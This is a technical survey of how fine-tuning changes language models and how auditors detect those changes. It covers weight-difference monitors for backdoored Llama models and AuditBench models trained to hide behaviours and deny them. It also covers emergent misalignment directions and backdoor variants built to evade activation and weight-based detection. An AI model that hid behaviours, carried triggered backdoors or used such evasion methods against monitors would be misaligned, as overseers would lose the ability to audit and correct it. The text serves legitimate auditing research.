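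To find the components that matter, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. It compares a normal prompt with one in which a mask replaces the crucial words, such as "tedious" in a film review, and uses gradients to estimate how much the resulting change in each connection affects the answer. They checked these estimates by feeding the signals from the masked prompt into the 400 top-scoring connections. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections. The top-scoring connections therefore matter more than random ones, though disrupting random ones also reduces performance substantially.

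Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly. On an entropy scale from 0 (everything in one layer) to 1 (the same amount in every layer), importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and the attention changes scored higher in every case. Changes in the representations were largest in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues call change and importance "largely uncorrelated" in one place and "weakly correlated" in another but give no coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear.

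The attention changes were much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, where the average KL divergence between old and new attention patterns was about 7 to 10, than in Llama-2-7B, where it stayed below about 1. If the unit is nats, a head that used to attend to a single token and now gives it a thousandth of its attention has a divergence of about 7. A change that large in the average head would probably break the model unless much of the attention moved between tokens with similar value outputs, which would leave the head's output almost unchanged. This is a guess, but it would explain why such large changes are weak evidence of importance.

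The correlations Li and colleagues do report concern whether fine-tuning on one task harms another. The harm was greater when the two tasks had more of their important components in common, and this correlation was positive in all four models (0.5 for GPT-2 Small). When Li and colleagues froze the shared components while training on the first task, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations tested, by 2% to 84% in relative terms. So changes to these components affect performance, even if other layers change more. But Li and colleagues didn't compare this with freezing the same number of other components, and some of the benefit may come simply from training less of the model.

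### Emergent misalignment as a direction and as a cache

Adding a vector to the residual stream can produce emergent misalignment, and removing one weakens it, which suggests that the behaviour is a direction. Swapping the prompt's key-value cache can also transfer or remove the behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model processes the prompt. Both can be true if fine-tuning adds the direction to the residual stream at the prompt tokens, and attention heads read it from there while the model writes its answer.

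Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector $r$ to the residual stream at the chat-template tokens, a set $T$ that is the same in every prompt. Ignoring changes in the keys for the moment, a later head's output at answer token $i$ shifts by

$$\tau_i\, W_O W_V\, r, \qquad \tau_i = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{ij},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the share of attention that the head gives to the template. An answer token with 60% of its attention on the template gets a shift twice as long as one with 30%, in exactly the same direction. Someone who compares activations at the answer tokens will find one direction. Someone who swaps caches will find that the behaviour moves with the cache. No head has to attend anywhere new.

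If the keys at the template tokens change too, $\tau_i$ changes, but the other tokens keep their proportions of the remaining attention. Loos and Eberle cite a related theoretical result by Petrov and colleagues (2024) about learned prefixes, which are trained keys and values placed before the text. Within one attention layer, such a prefix can only bias a head's output, not change how the head divides its attention among the words of the text.

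This account is an interpretation that combines separate experiments. Loos and Eberle swapped caches but did not extract a misalignment direction, while Nadaf worked with directions in a different model and did not swap caches. Both used bad medical, financial and sports advice as training data.

Two other findings, both described by Loos and Eberle, fit the account. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) took a model that had become misaligned despite a defence during training and replaced its residual stream at the prompt positions with the base model's. Misalignment fell, most of all when they did this in early layers. Arditi and colleagues (2024) read their refusal direction at the template tokens after the instruction. Refusal is a different behaviour, but this shows that template tokens can hold a direction that matters for the answer.

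The weight updates don't have to write the direction themselves. When Nadaf projected his persona subspace out of the residual stream throughout training, misalignment disappeared. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient barely changed the result (26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the projection). Presumably an update can write some other vector that later layers then move into the subspace.

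Full fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the account. In Loos and Eberle's experiments, fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8% of the time, but the base model did so at most 1% of the time when it used the fine-tuned models' prompt caches. Giving the fine-tuned models the base model's prompt cache also removed nearly all the misalignment. Neither the altered cache nor the altered weights alone reproduced the original rate, so full fine-tuning may also change how the answer tokens read or use the signal.

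Fine-tuned models may not all share a single misalignment direction. The evidence that they do is that the directions found in models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extended the comparison to other kinds of training data. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but removing from it the direction found in an insecure-code model with the same base increased its misalignment. Any test of the account should therefore use each model's own direction.

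The obvious test is to remove that direction only at the prompt tokens, and then only at the generated ones:

| Removal at prompt tokens | Removal at generated tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment falls | Misalignment falls | The prompt carries the direction, and attention delivers it in much the same form |
| Misalignment falls | Little changes | The prompt carries the direction, but attention turns it into a different vector |
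| Little changes | Misalignment falls | The direction first appears at the generated tokens |
| Little changes | Little changes | Either place is enough, or the behaviour doesn't need the direction |

The second row is possible because a head writes $W_O W_V r$ rather than $r$. Removing the direction at both places at once would help interpret the last row, since misalignment should then fall if either place alone is enough to produce it.

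The test needs a separate run for the last prompt token, because the model also uses it to predict the first word of the answer, and it accounted for a large part of the shift in the cache experiments. Removing the direction at only a few layers could fail because the layers in between write it back. Researchers also usually compute the direction from activations at answer tokens, and the prompt may hold the same signal in a different form. They would have to extract a direction at the template tokens as well before treating a null result there as evidence against the account.

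Small adapters would make the test easier to interpret. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter can produce the behaviour. Such an adapter changes only one weight matrix, and an experimenter can switch it on for the prompt and off for the answer, or the other way round.

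## What do weight comparisons reveal?

The weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including behaviours that appear only on rare prompts, so an auditor doesn't have to guess those prompts first. But for a model with 7 billion parameters, the difference is 7 billion small, unlabelled numbers, and the auditor has to summarise them somehow.

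### Size, singular values and stable rank

The simplest way to summarise a weight difference $\Delta W$ is by its size. The sum of its squared entries, called its energy, can be compared between layers or types of matrix. Dividing the size of the difference by the size of the original matrix gives a relative change, which can rank the matrices differently. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B with MedGemma-4B, a version specialised for medicine. The MLP matrices accounted for 65% of the energy, but the query and key matrices had changed by about 37% of their original size, and two of the three types of MLP matrix by only about 25%.

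Singular value decomposition (SVD) also shows the directions of a change. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one updates,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term responds to a pattern $v_i$ in the matrix's input and adds a multiple of the direction $u_i$ to its output. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength, and the strongest term comes first. The $u_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. Each term has the same form as a rank-one adapter, so even a full fine-tune is equivalent to a sum of such adapters.

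The stable rank measures how far the strongest term dominates:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

For singular values 3, 1 and 1, the stable rank is $(9+1+1)/9 \approx 1.22$. The ordinary rank is 3, but the largest singular value accounts for 82% of the sum of squares, so the matrix is close to rank one. With three equal singular values, the stable rank would also be 3.

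Whether a stable rank is low depends on the size of the matrix. A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, so Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared real updates with random matrices of the same shape. After instruction training of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the update's singular values were above 1% of the largest one, compared with 99.6% for noise, so by this count the update looks almost random. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. A few directions stand out, although the many weaker ones together hold most of the energy.

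A low stable rank doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the model something simple or specific. When Altaf trained the same model on Wikipedia articles or Python code, the stable rank was nearly the same as for instruction data. It was less than half as high for Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, which leaves the model little to learn beyond word frequencies.

Another of Altaf's tests shows how little can be learned from the singular values alone. The real update turns the Qwen3-0.6B base model, which solves 59.5% of the GSM8K problems, into an assistant that solves 64.5%. Altaf kept the singular values of this update but replaced all its directions with random ones. Adding the randomized update to the base model cut its accuracy to 5.8%. The two updates have the same energy and stable rank in every matrix, so the difference in behaviour must come from the directions.

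### What a direction means depends on the matrix

Gradient descent gives some reason to expect the leading directions to be meaningful. When it adjusts a matrix for a single input vector, it adds a rank-one update whose $v$ is that input. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) notes that any number of steps on the same input still add up to a rank-one update. Over many examples, whatever the inputs have in common should therefore build up in the leading terms. This is only an intuition, because optimisers and real training data are more complicated.

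What a term means depends on the matrix it changes:

| Changed matrix | $v$ is a pattern in | $u$ is a direction in |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix $W_O$ | The values that the heads have collected | The residual stream |
| MLP down-projection | The MLP block's inner activations | The residual stream |
| Value matrix $W_V$ | The residual stream of the token that a head reads | The head's values, which $W_O$ still has to transform |
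| Query matrix $W_Q$ | The residual stream of the token that attends | The queries, which act only through the keys |
| Key matrix $W_K$ | The residual stream of the token that receives attention | The keys, which act only through the queries |

For an output matrix or a down-projection, $u$ is the direction that the change writes into the residual stream. An auditor can compare $u$ with activations, turn it into token scores or project it out.

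A query-matrix update with output direction $u$ affects attention only through the dot product of $u$ with the keys. Since $u \cdot k_j = (W_K^\top u)\cdot h_j$, the residual-stream direction that makes a token attract more attention is $W_K^\top u$. For example, if all keys have the form $(0, y)$, an update with $u = (1, 0)$ does nothing, even with a singular value of 100, while one with $u = (0, 1)$ and a singular value of 0.5 can redirect attention. Ranking these updates by singular value would put the one that has no effect first.

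If fine-tuning has changed both the query and key matrices, the change in their product, $W_K^\top W_Q$, is more informative than the change in either matrix alone. It is computed separately for each head (and, with rotary position encoding, for each distance between tokens). Its singular vectors come in pairs that lie in the residual stream, where one vector describes the tokens that attend and the other describes the tokens they attend to. The change in the product doesn't show what the head will write as a result, because that also depends on the value outputs of the tokens in the prompt.

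### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning wrote

Zhong and Raghunathan used only output matrices and down-projections, where $u$ can be read directly. They took the 20 leading $u$ vectors from each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. Their method flags a new conversation if the similarity for any token falls outside these ranges.

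The main test used backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The monitor had processed about 45,000 ordinary conversations.

| How the model acquired the backdoor | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
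| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan report a detection rate of 93 to 100% in their text, but that range excludes the second row. They attribute the lower detection rates in that row to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal ranges. With rarer words, detection after the prompt rose to 53%, but detection by the end of the answer was still only 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

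The measured false alarm rate is lower than the theoretical limit. After $n$ conversations, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given range and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. The Llama 2 monitor has 1,160 directions in 29 layers, with separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens, which gives a limit of roughly 10%. The measured rates are below 1%, presumably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once.

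The monitor also worked on models trained to forget a topic, but less evenly. It flagged 91% of answers about Harry Potter in one such model and 95% of answers on harmful subjects in another. In a third model, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36%. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% in all three.

Because the directions come from the weights, the auditor doesn't need an example of the trigger to find them. But the monitor would miss two kinds of change. First, its normal ranges come from the fine-tuned model itself, so a vector that fine-tuning adds on every text falls within those ranges. For example, the monitor wouldn't flag a model that always answers in German. Second, if fine-tuning changed only query and key matrices, the differences that the monitor uses would be zero, so it would have no directions to watch.

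The detection results also don't show that each leading direction stands for a behaviour. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The second model learned no preference, but the 16 leading $u$ directions of its updates overlapped with the first model's about as much (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1) as those from a rerun of the original training with a different random seed (0.28). The first model's preference was fairly weak (it chose the better answer 65% of the time), but the leading directions barely depended on it. The monitor can still work, because only one of more than a thousand directions has to respond to the trigger.

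Interpreting the directions is harder than monitoring them. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three released chat models and had a language model summarise the conversations with the most extreme similarity to each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of suitable answers, and the other models used them in 26% and 6%. But no summary mentioned political content, although it made up 2 to 4% of the fine-tuning data of another model, OLMo. Many directions also matched a mixture of unrelated topics.

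Weight comparisons require the right base model. Altaf found that the obvious base for one OLMo 2 checkpoint was not its parent, since the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.00. Yet the difference between these unrelated models had almost the same stable rank as the real update. Someone hiding a change could also reorder the model's internal dimensions, which would preserve its behaviour but make the subtraction meaningless. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the size of the resulting difference would reveal the reordering.

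### Keeping only the strongest term

If the leading term of each difference carries the behaviour, a model that keeps only those terms should still show it. One test of this used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the set by training Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it, written as invented evaluations of the assistant.

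Both kinds of model often admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them not to confess. They used two methods to implant each of the 14 behaviours and two to conceal it, which produced 56 models. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for concealment while keeping the behaviour's adapter frozen, and the final weight difference is the sum of the two adapters' weight changes.

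*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reduced every matrix in these differences to its leading term. Researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about unusual habits, and another language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85 to 98% of attempts for models trained on documents, but in 18 to 38% for those trained on conversations. One model's hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With the full adapter, it gave a bland answer about hedging too much. With the truncated adapter, it came close to describing the behaviour, saying that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

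The researchers first observed that most matrices in an example adapter had stable ranks between 1 and 2. They suggested that the leading term holds the behaviour and the weaker ones the concealment, so truncation removes only the concealment. They offered two explanations for the gap between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations. The first is that models trained on documents were better able to report their behaviour. The documents state it in words, and before concealment training these models confessed 59% of the time, against 10.5% for models trained on conversations. If truncation only undoes the concealment, it can't reveal what a model was never able to report. The second is that stable ranks were higher in the models trained on conversations, so behaviour and concealment may not separate as cleanly there.

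The researchers say that this mechanism is unverified and that there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to put two behaviours into separate singular terms. When the weight difference is the sum of two rank-one adapters, SVD recovers each one exactly if their input patterns are at right angles, their output directions are at right angles, and one adapter is stronger than the other. If the adapters are equally strong, and their input patterns and output directions are each 45 degrees apart, the leading term lies exactly halfway between them and truncation keeps some of each. If the concealment is the stronger of the two, truncation could keep it and discard the behaviour.

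Alternatively, truncation may help because it makes the whole update smaller. Altaf found something like this with a milder edit of Qwen3-0.6B. The edit weakened the tail of the update and kept the strongest directions at full strength. It raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.6 points, while shrinking the whole update evenly to the same size raised it by 3.4 points. For AuditBench, the corresponding control would be to scale down the full adapter and ask the same 15 questions. Comparing the leading terms with the two original adapters would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

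The method did poorly on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, such as a preference for numbers with a decimal place ("15.0 push-ups"). With one term per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two or three terms, it identified three biases, but it suspected that reward models were involved only when it had three terms. The stable ranks were much higher for this model, as expected if the habits are spread over many terms. Since an ordinary fine-tune also changes many things at once, AuditBench may be an unusually easy case.

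Successful truncation is also weak evidence that a behaviour is a fixed vector, because a rank-one change can still redirect attention or respond to a single word, and the truncated model has a separate rank-one term in every adapted matrix. That can mean hundreds of terms in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Large updates in large matrices

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* also shows why the raw size of updates is misleading. Its second pair of models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, another medical specialist. The MLP matrices held 87.8% of the update's energy, but they also hold 87.4% of the parameters, so the average MLP weight changed about as much as the average attention weight. The 87.8% share is therefore not evidence that medical training took place mainly in the MLPs.

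To test what the updates do, the experimenters added parts of them to the general model and measured how much of the specialist's gain appeared. The specialist had answered about 82 more of 1,810 medical questions correctly than the general model, a gain of 4.5 percentage points.

| Part of the update added | Share of the parameters | Share of the medical gain |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP and attention matrices | 100% | 118% |
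| MLP matrices | 87.4% | 102% |
| Attention matrices | 12.6% | 34% |
| Random matrices with as many parameters as the MLP matrices | about 87% | 112% |
| Random matrices with as much energy as the MLP matrices | not stated | 110% |

(Shares above 100% mean the result slightly exceeded the specialist's score.) The random selections did at least as well as the MLP matrices, and *Beyond Endpoint Gains* concludes that the MLP's success doesn't show that medical knowledge is specifically in the MLP. That conclusion is fair, but the control is weaker than it sounds because the random selections are also mostly MLP matrices, with some attention added. Attention has only 12.6% of the parameters, so any selection of 87% must include at least about 86% of the MLP parameters.

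Removing parts of the complete update gives a clearer contrast. The model kept 29% of the gain without its MLP changes and 76% without its attention changes, so the MLP changes contributed more in total. But the attention changes had a large effect for their size, producing 34% of the gain on their own with 12.6% of the parameters. As in the experiments of Li and colleagues, measuring the size of a change is a poor substitute for testing its effect.

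### Can the query-key and value-output differences tell the mechanisms apart?

The algebra suggests that routing changes could be diagnosed by comparing how fine-tuning changes the query and key matrices with how it changes the value and output matrices. No study seems to have tested whether this comparison distinguishes routing changes from additive shifts, though a few have measured some of these weight differences for other purposes.

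The closest test of routing against writing is another experiment in *Beyond Endpoint Gains*, which added the update of one matrix type at a time to Qwen2.5-7B. Out of 1,810 questions, the query update gained one correct answer, the key update lost three, the value update gained five and the output update gained 15. The query and output matrices have the same shape in this model, so size doesn't explain the difference between their results. The results favour writing over routing, but a difference of a few questions is well within chance. Testing the query and key updates separately also leaves out the part of the change in attention scores that needs both.

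*TopoTuner* (2026) measured how far query, key, value and output weights drift during fine-tuning, to choose which of them to train. After training on GSM8K, the output matrices had drifted more than the query and key matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but less in Qwen3-8B. Since the task was the same, the order apparently depends on the model as well as on what it learns. The measure is also sensitive to weights that start near zero, because it divides each weight's change by its original value. A weight that moves from 0.0001 to 0.0011 counts 100 times as much as one that moves from 0.1 to 0.11.

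Stable rank runs into a similar problem. These figures, calculated from Altaf's results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, show how many times lower the stable rank of each update was than that of a random matrix of the same shape:

| Matrix | Instruction data | Wikipedia | Wikipedia with scrambled word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 7.9 | 8.1 | 23 |
| Key | 8.4 | 7.4 | 12 |
| Value | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Output | 4.4 | 4.4 | 12 |

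Training on plain Wikipedia text gives almost the same pattern as instruction training. The first column suggests a few precise changes to where the model attends and more diffuse changes to what it writes, but these may not be specific to instruction training.

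## What do activation comparisons reveal, and what can they miss?

An auditor who can run both models can give them the same text and subtract one residual stream from the other, without having to interpret the weights. This can pick up the effects of changes to any matrix, including the query and key matrices, which Zhong and Raghunathan's weight monitor ignores. But it works only on text that the two models process differently, and the auditor may not know which text that is.

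### The Activation Difference Lens

For narrow fine-tunes, almost any text will do, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning data. At the middle layer, it averages the activation difference separately for each of the first five token positions:

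$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x} \delta_j(x), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 4.$$

ADL then decodes each average into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the vector, as if it were a final residual stream, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each word appears twice with an arrow in between, inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at the last token, and records which token the model predicts next. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, the predictions included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

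ADL also uses the average as a steering vector. It adds a multiple of the average at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts, and an automated search finds the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent. One of the models had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. When this model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its answer included the phrase "a cozy cat coffee".

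Finally, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 receives the decoded tokens, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each prompt, and has to describe what the fine-tuning taught. It may also query both models a limited number of times. Another language model, given the right answer, grades the description from 1 to 5. For a model trained on false facts, naming only the topic earns a 2, and higher grades require specific facts.

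Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. The table gives the share of fine-tunes for which the agent's average grade reached each level:

| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
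|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent instead of GPT-5 made no clear difference, but ADL's advantage varied by type of fine-tune. Agents without ADL did well on the guessing-game models, whose responses refer openly to the game. For the misaligned models, the ADL results alone revealed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases.

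In a harder version of the test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model from before chat training, which meant the difference also included everything chat training changed. For false facts in two models, the agent still did about as well, so the trace of the narrow fine-tune was strong enough to stand out.

### What averaging keeps and discards

At any one position, the average squared length of the activation difference splits into two parts:

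$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar\delta\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta - \bar\delta\|^2 .$$

ADL uses only the average shift, $\bar\delta$. This captures all of a perfectly additive shift, which is entirely in the first term. But a routing change can be entirely in the second term, in which case ADL misses it. This happens in the two-token example, where the shifts in the two texts cancel when averaged.

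Comparing activations at the first few tokens makes routing changes even harder to see. At the first position, a head with ordinary softmax attention must give its only available token a weight of 1, whatever its queries and keys are. A fine-tune restricted to query and key matrices therefore changes nothing there. At the second position, it can only move attention between two tokens. Some models also start every text with the same marker token, where the activation difference is the same vector for every text, whichever matrices fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues also looked at positions up to 128 and found that later ones still revealed something about the training data, but generally less.

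Web text also lacks the chat-template tokens where Loos and Eberle found much of the shift for habits such as answering in German. If fine-tuning added a signal only at those tokens, the average over web text would not contain it. ADL does detect some emergently misaligned models, so at least part of the change in those models must occur outside the template tokens.

ADL can detect a constant shift even when it is only a small part of the total. If the varying part points in random directions, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks it to about a hundredth of its typical length. A constant part of a few percent would then dominate the average, and both Patchscope and steering scale up that average before using it. A clear ADL result therefore shows that some of the shift is constant, but not that most of it is, or that the behaviour depends on the constant part.

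### Why ordinary text in the training data hides the trace

Minder and colleagues think the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its training loss by leaning towards cakes at every token, without checking what the text is about. To test this, they ran both models side by side and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's:

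$$\tilde h = h^{\text{fine-tuned}} + P\,(h^{\text{base}} - h^{\text{fine-tuned}}), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

This replacement made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting. In Gemma, it made those predictions slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions worsened them by a similar amount.

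If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues took 40,000 documents with false facts and mixed in different amounts of web text. One web text for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With twice as much web text as documents, steered answers were barely more similar to the training data than unsteered ones, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen3-1.7B. The models also learned the false facts less well. This decline was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the one-to-ten mix had removed the trace completely, and much smaller in the other two models.

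A plausible explanation is that a constant push towards cakes does not raise the training loss when every text is about cakes, but does raise it on other texts, so a model trained on a mix has to learn when to apply the push. The model can still retain what it learned about cakes, but as a change that depends on the context. This would also explain why fine-tuning on a moderately narrow domain left a weaker trace and ordinary chat training left little or none. For a model fine-tuned on varied data, an empty ADL result is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

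### Decoding a difference by its downstream effect

The logit lens decodes a direction from the middle of the network as if the remaining layers would leave it alone. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, instead decode what the direction turns into at the last layer. They use the J-lens, a matrix that estimates how a small change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer $L$ at that position and all later ones:

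$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\left[\,\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

ADL-J, their variant of ADL, applies the output layer to $J_\ell\bar\delta_j$ instead of $\bar\delta_j$. They also tried a refined version, the J++-lens, which computes a separate matrix for each of eight groups of similar activations. It then combines the matrices, giving little or negative weight to groups whose readouts make no sense.

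The sum over later positions includes effects that travel through attention. However, the J-lens averages over texts, so it may not describe any single case well for a vector whose effect depends on the prompt, such as the one from the trigger task.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version adds a fact about whales to its answers when the prompt contains the string «DEPLOY-7». Each method ranks about 72,500 words, and its score is the highest rank of any of five target words, such as "whale" and "ocean". For comparison, they also took the leading output directions of the weight differences, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, and decoded them into words.

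They then built three variants of the whale model to evade detection. In the suppressed variant, a training penalty discourages the model from giving the target words noticeable probability when the trigger is absent. In the permuted variant, they reordered and rescaled the hidden units inside each block, which changes the weights but not what the model computes. For the last variant, they trained an adapter only on the "reading" matrices, which take their input from the residual stream.

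| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Suppressed | Permuted | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| ADL, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |

ADL can find a backdoor on text without the trigger. The ordinary whale model never mentioned whales when answering such prompts, but it gave whale words slightly more probability than the base model did, which was enough for ADL to detect the backdoor. The penalty removes this increase, and ADL then misses the backdoor. Other signs of it might remain in the list, since the penalty applies to the same words that the score is based on. The weight difference is unaffected by suppression but fails on the other two variants, where ADL succeeds easily.

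The last column comes close to testing whether ADL can detect a fine-tune restricted to query and key matrices, but the adapter also covered value matrices and the MLP gate and up-projections. Changes to a value matrix shift a head's output along fixed directions. Most attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B also don't use softmax attention. The improvement from rank 131 to rank 4 is hard to interpret too, because the ordinary backdoor came from full fine-tuning and this variant from LoRA. A cleaner test would train only query and key matrices in a model with softmax attention throughout, and apply ADL well beyond the first five tokens.

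ADL did much worse on behaviours without a characteristic word. Another of the backdoored models complies with harmful requests when its trigger is present, and the target words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". With the logit lens, the highest-ranked of these came 1,540th after full fine-tuning and 6,568th after LoRA, and both ranks were worse with the J-lens. ADL also did poorly on a model that turns negative about Elon Musk, where the highest-ranked word of criticism came 2,209th.

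Using the weight difference with the J++-lens placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a suppressed variant of each. But a target word can rank high without a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For harmful compliance trained with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, this result is evidence only that fine-tuning affected refusal, not that a trigger turns it off. The test was also easier than a real audit, where nobody knows the target words beforehand and poisoned examples may make up far less than the 20 to 50% of training data used here.

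### Dictionaries of directions

An average gives one vector per position. A sparse autoencoder can describe the same activations with a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at any token. It learns the dictionary by reconstructing each activation from as few features as possible. A difference autoencoder learns from activation differences instead, so each feature represents one way fine-tuning shifts the residual stream.

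This can recover some of the changes that averaging hides. In the two-token example, a difference autoencoder could learn one feature for the shift in the first text and another for the shift in the second, because features active on different texts can't cancel each other. But the features would describe the results of the routing change, not the change itself. If a rerouted head copies whatever content the capitalised token carries, the activation difference could be almost any content. The dictionary would then need a feature for every kind of content, and the list of features wouldn't show that capital letters were the cause.

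A crosscoder compares the models in a different way. It combines the activations of both models, $a$ from the base and $b$ from the fine-tune, into one list of feature strengths $z$, and reconstructs each activation with its own dictionary:

$$\hat a = W_{\text{base}}\,z, \qquad \hat b = W_{\text{ft}}\,z .$$

Each feature has two vectors, one per model. If the vectors are equally long, the models share the feature. If the fine-tuned model's vector is much longer, the feature is probably new or much stronger in that model.

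According to Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, this works poorly for narrow fine-tunes. What fine-tuning changed contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for what the two models have in common. Their remedy is to reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ, whose strengths are $z_\Delta$, and to require these features to predict the activation difference by themselves:

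$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\|\,(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\,\big\|^2 .$$

Here the two dictionaries contain only the columns for the reserved features. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Unlike random web text, the fine-tuned model's answers can contain the behaviour.

The test covered ten fine-tunes, of the same four types that Minder and colleagues used, on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each fine-tune, the experimenters picked the three features whose vector lengths were most unequal across the two models. A method succeeded if steering with one of these features produced or suppressed the behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated that feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier crosscoder design succeeded on six, and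 two versions of another succeeded on four each, though five are listed for one of them.

The method found no spurious differences between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For all the reserved features, the length of one vector divided by the sum of both lengths was between 0.492 and 0.506. In the emergently misaligned models, the method found a feature that strongly induced misalignment when added to the base model but had a weaker effect when subtracted from the fine-tuned one. Experiments with single misalignment directions had shown the same imbalance.

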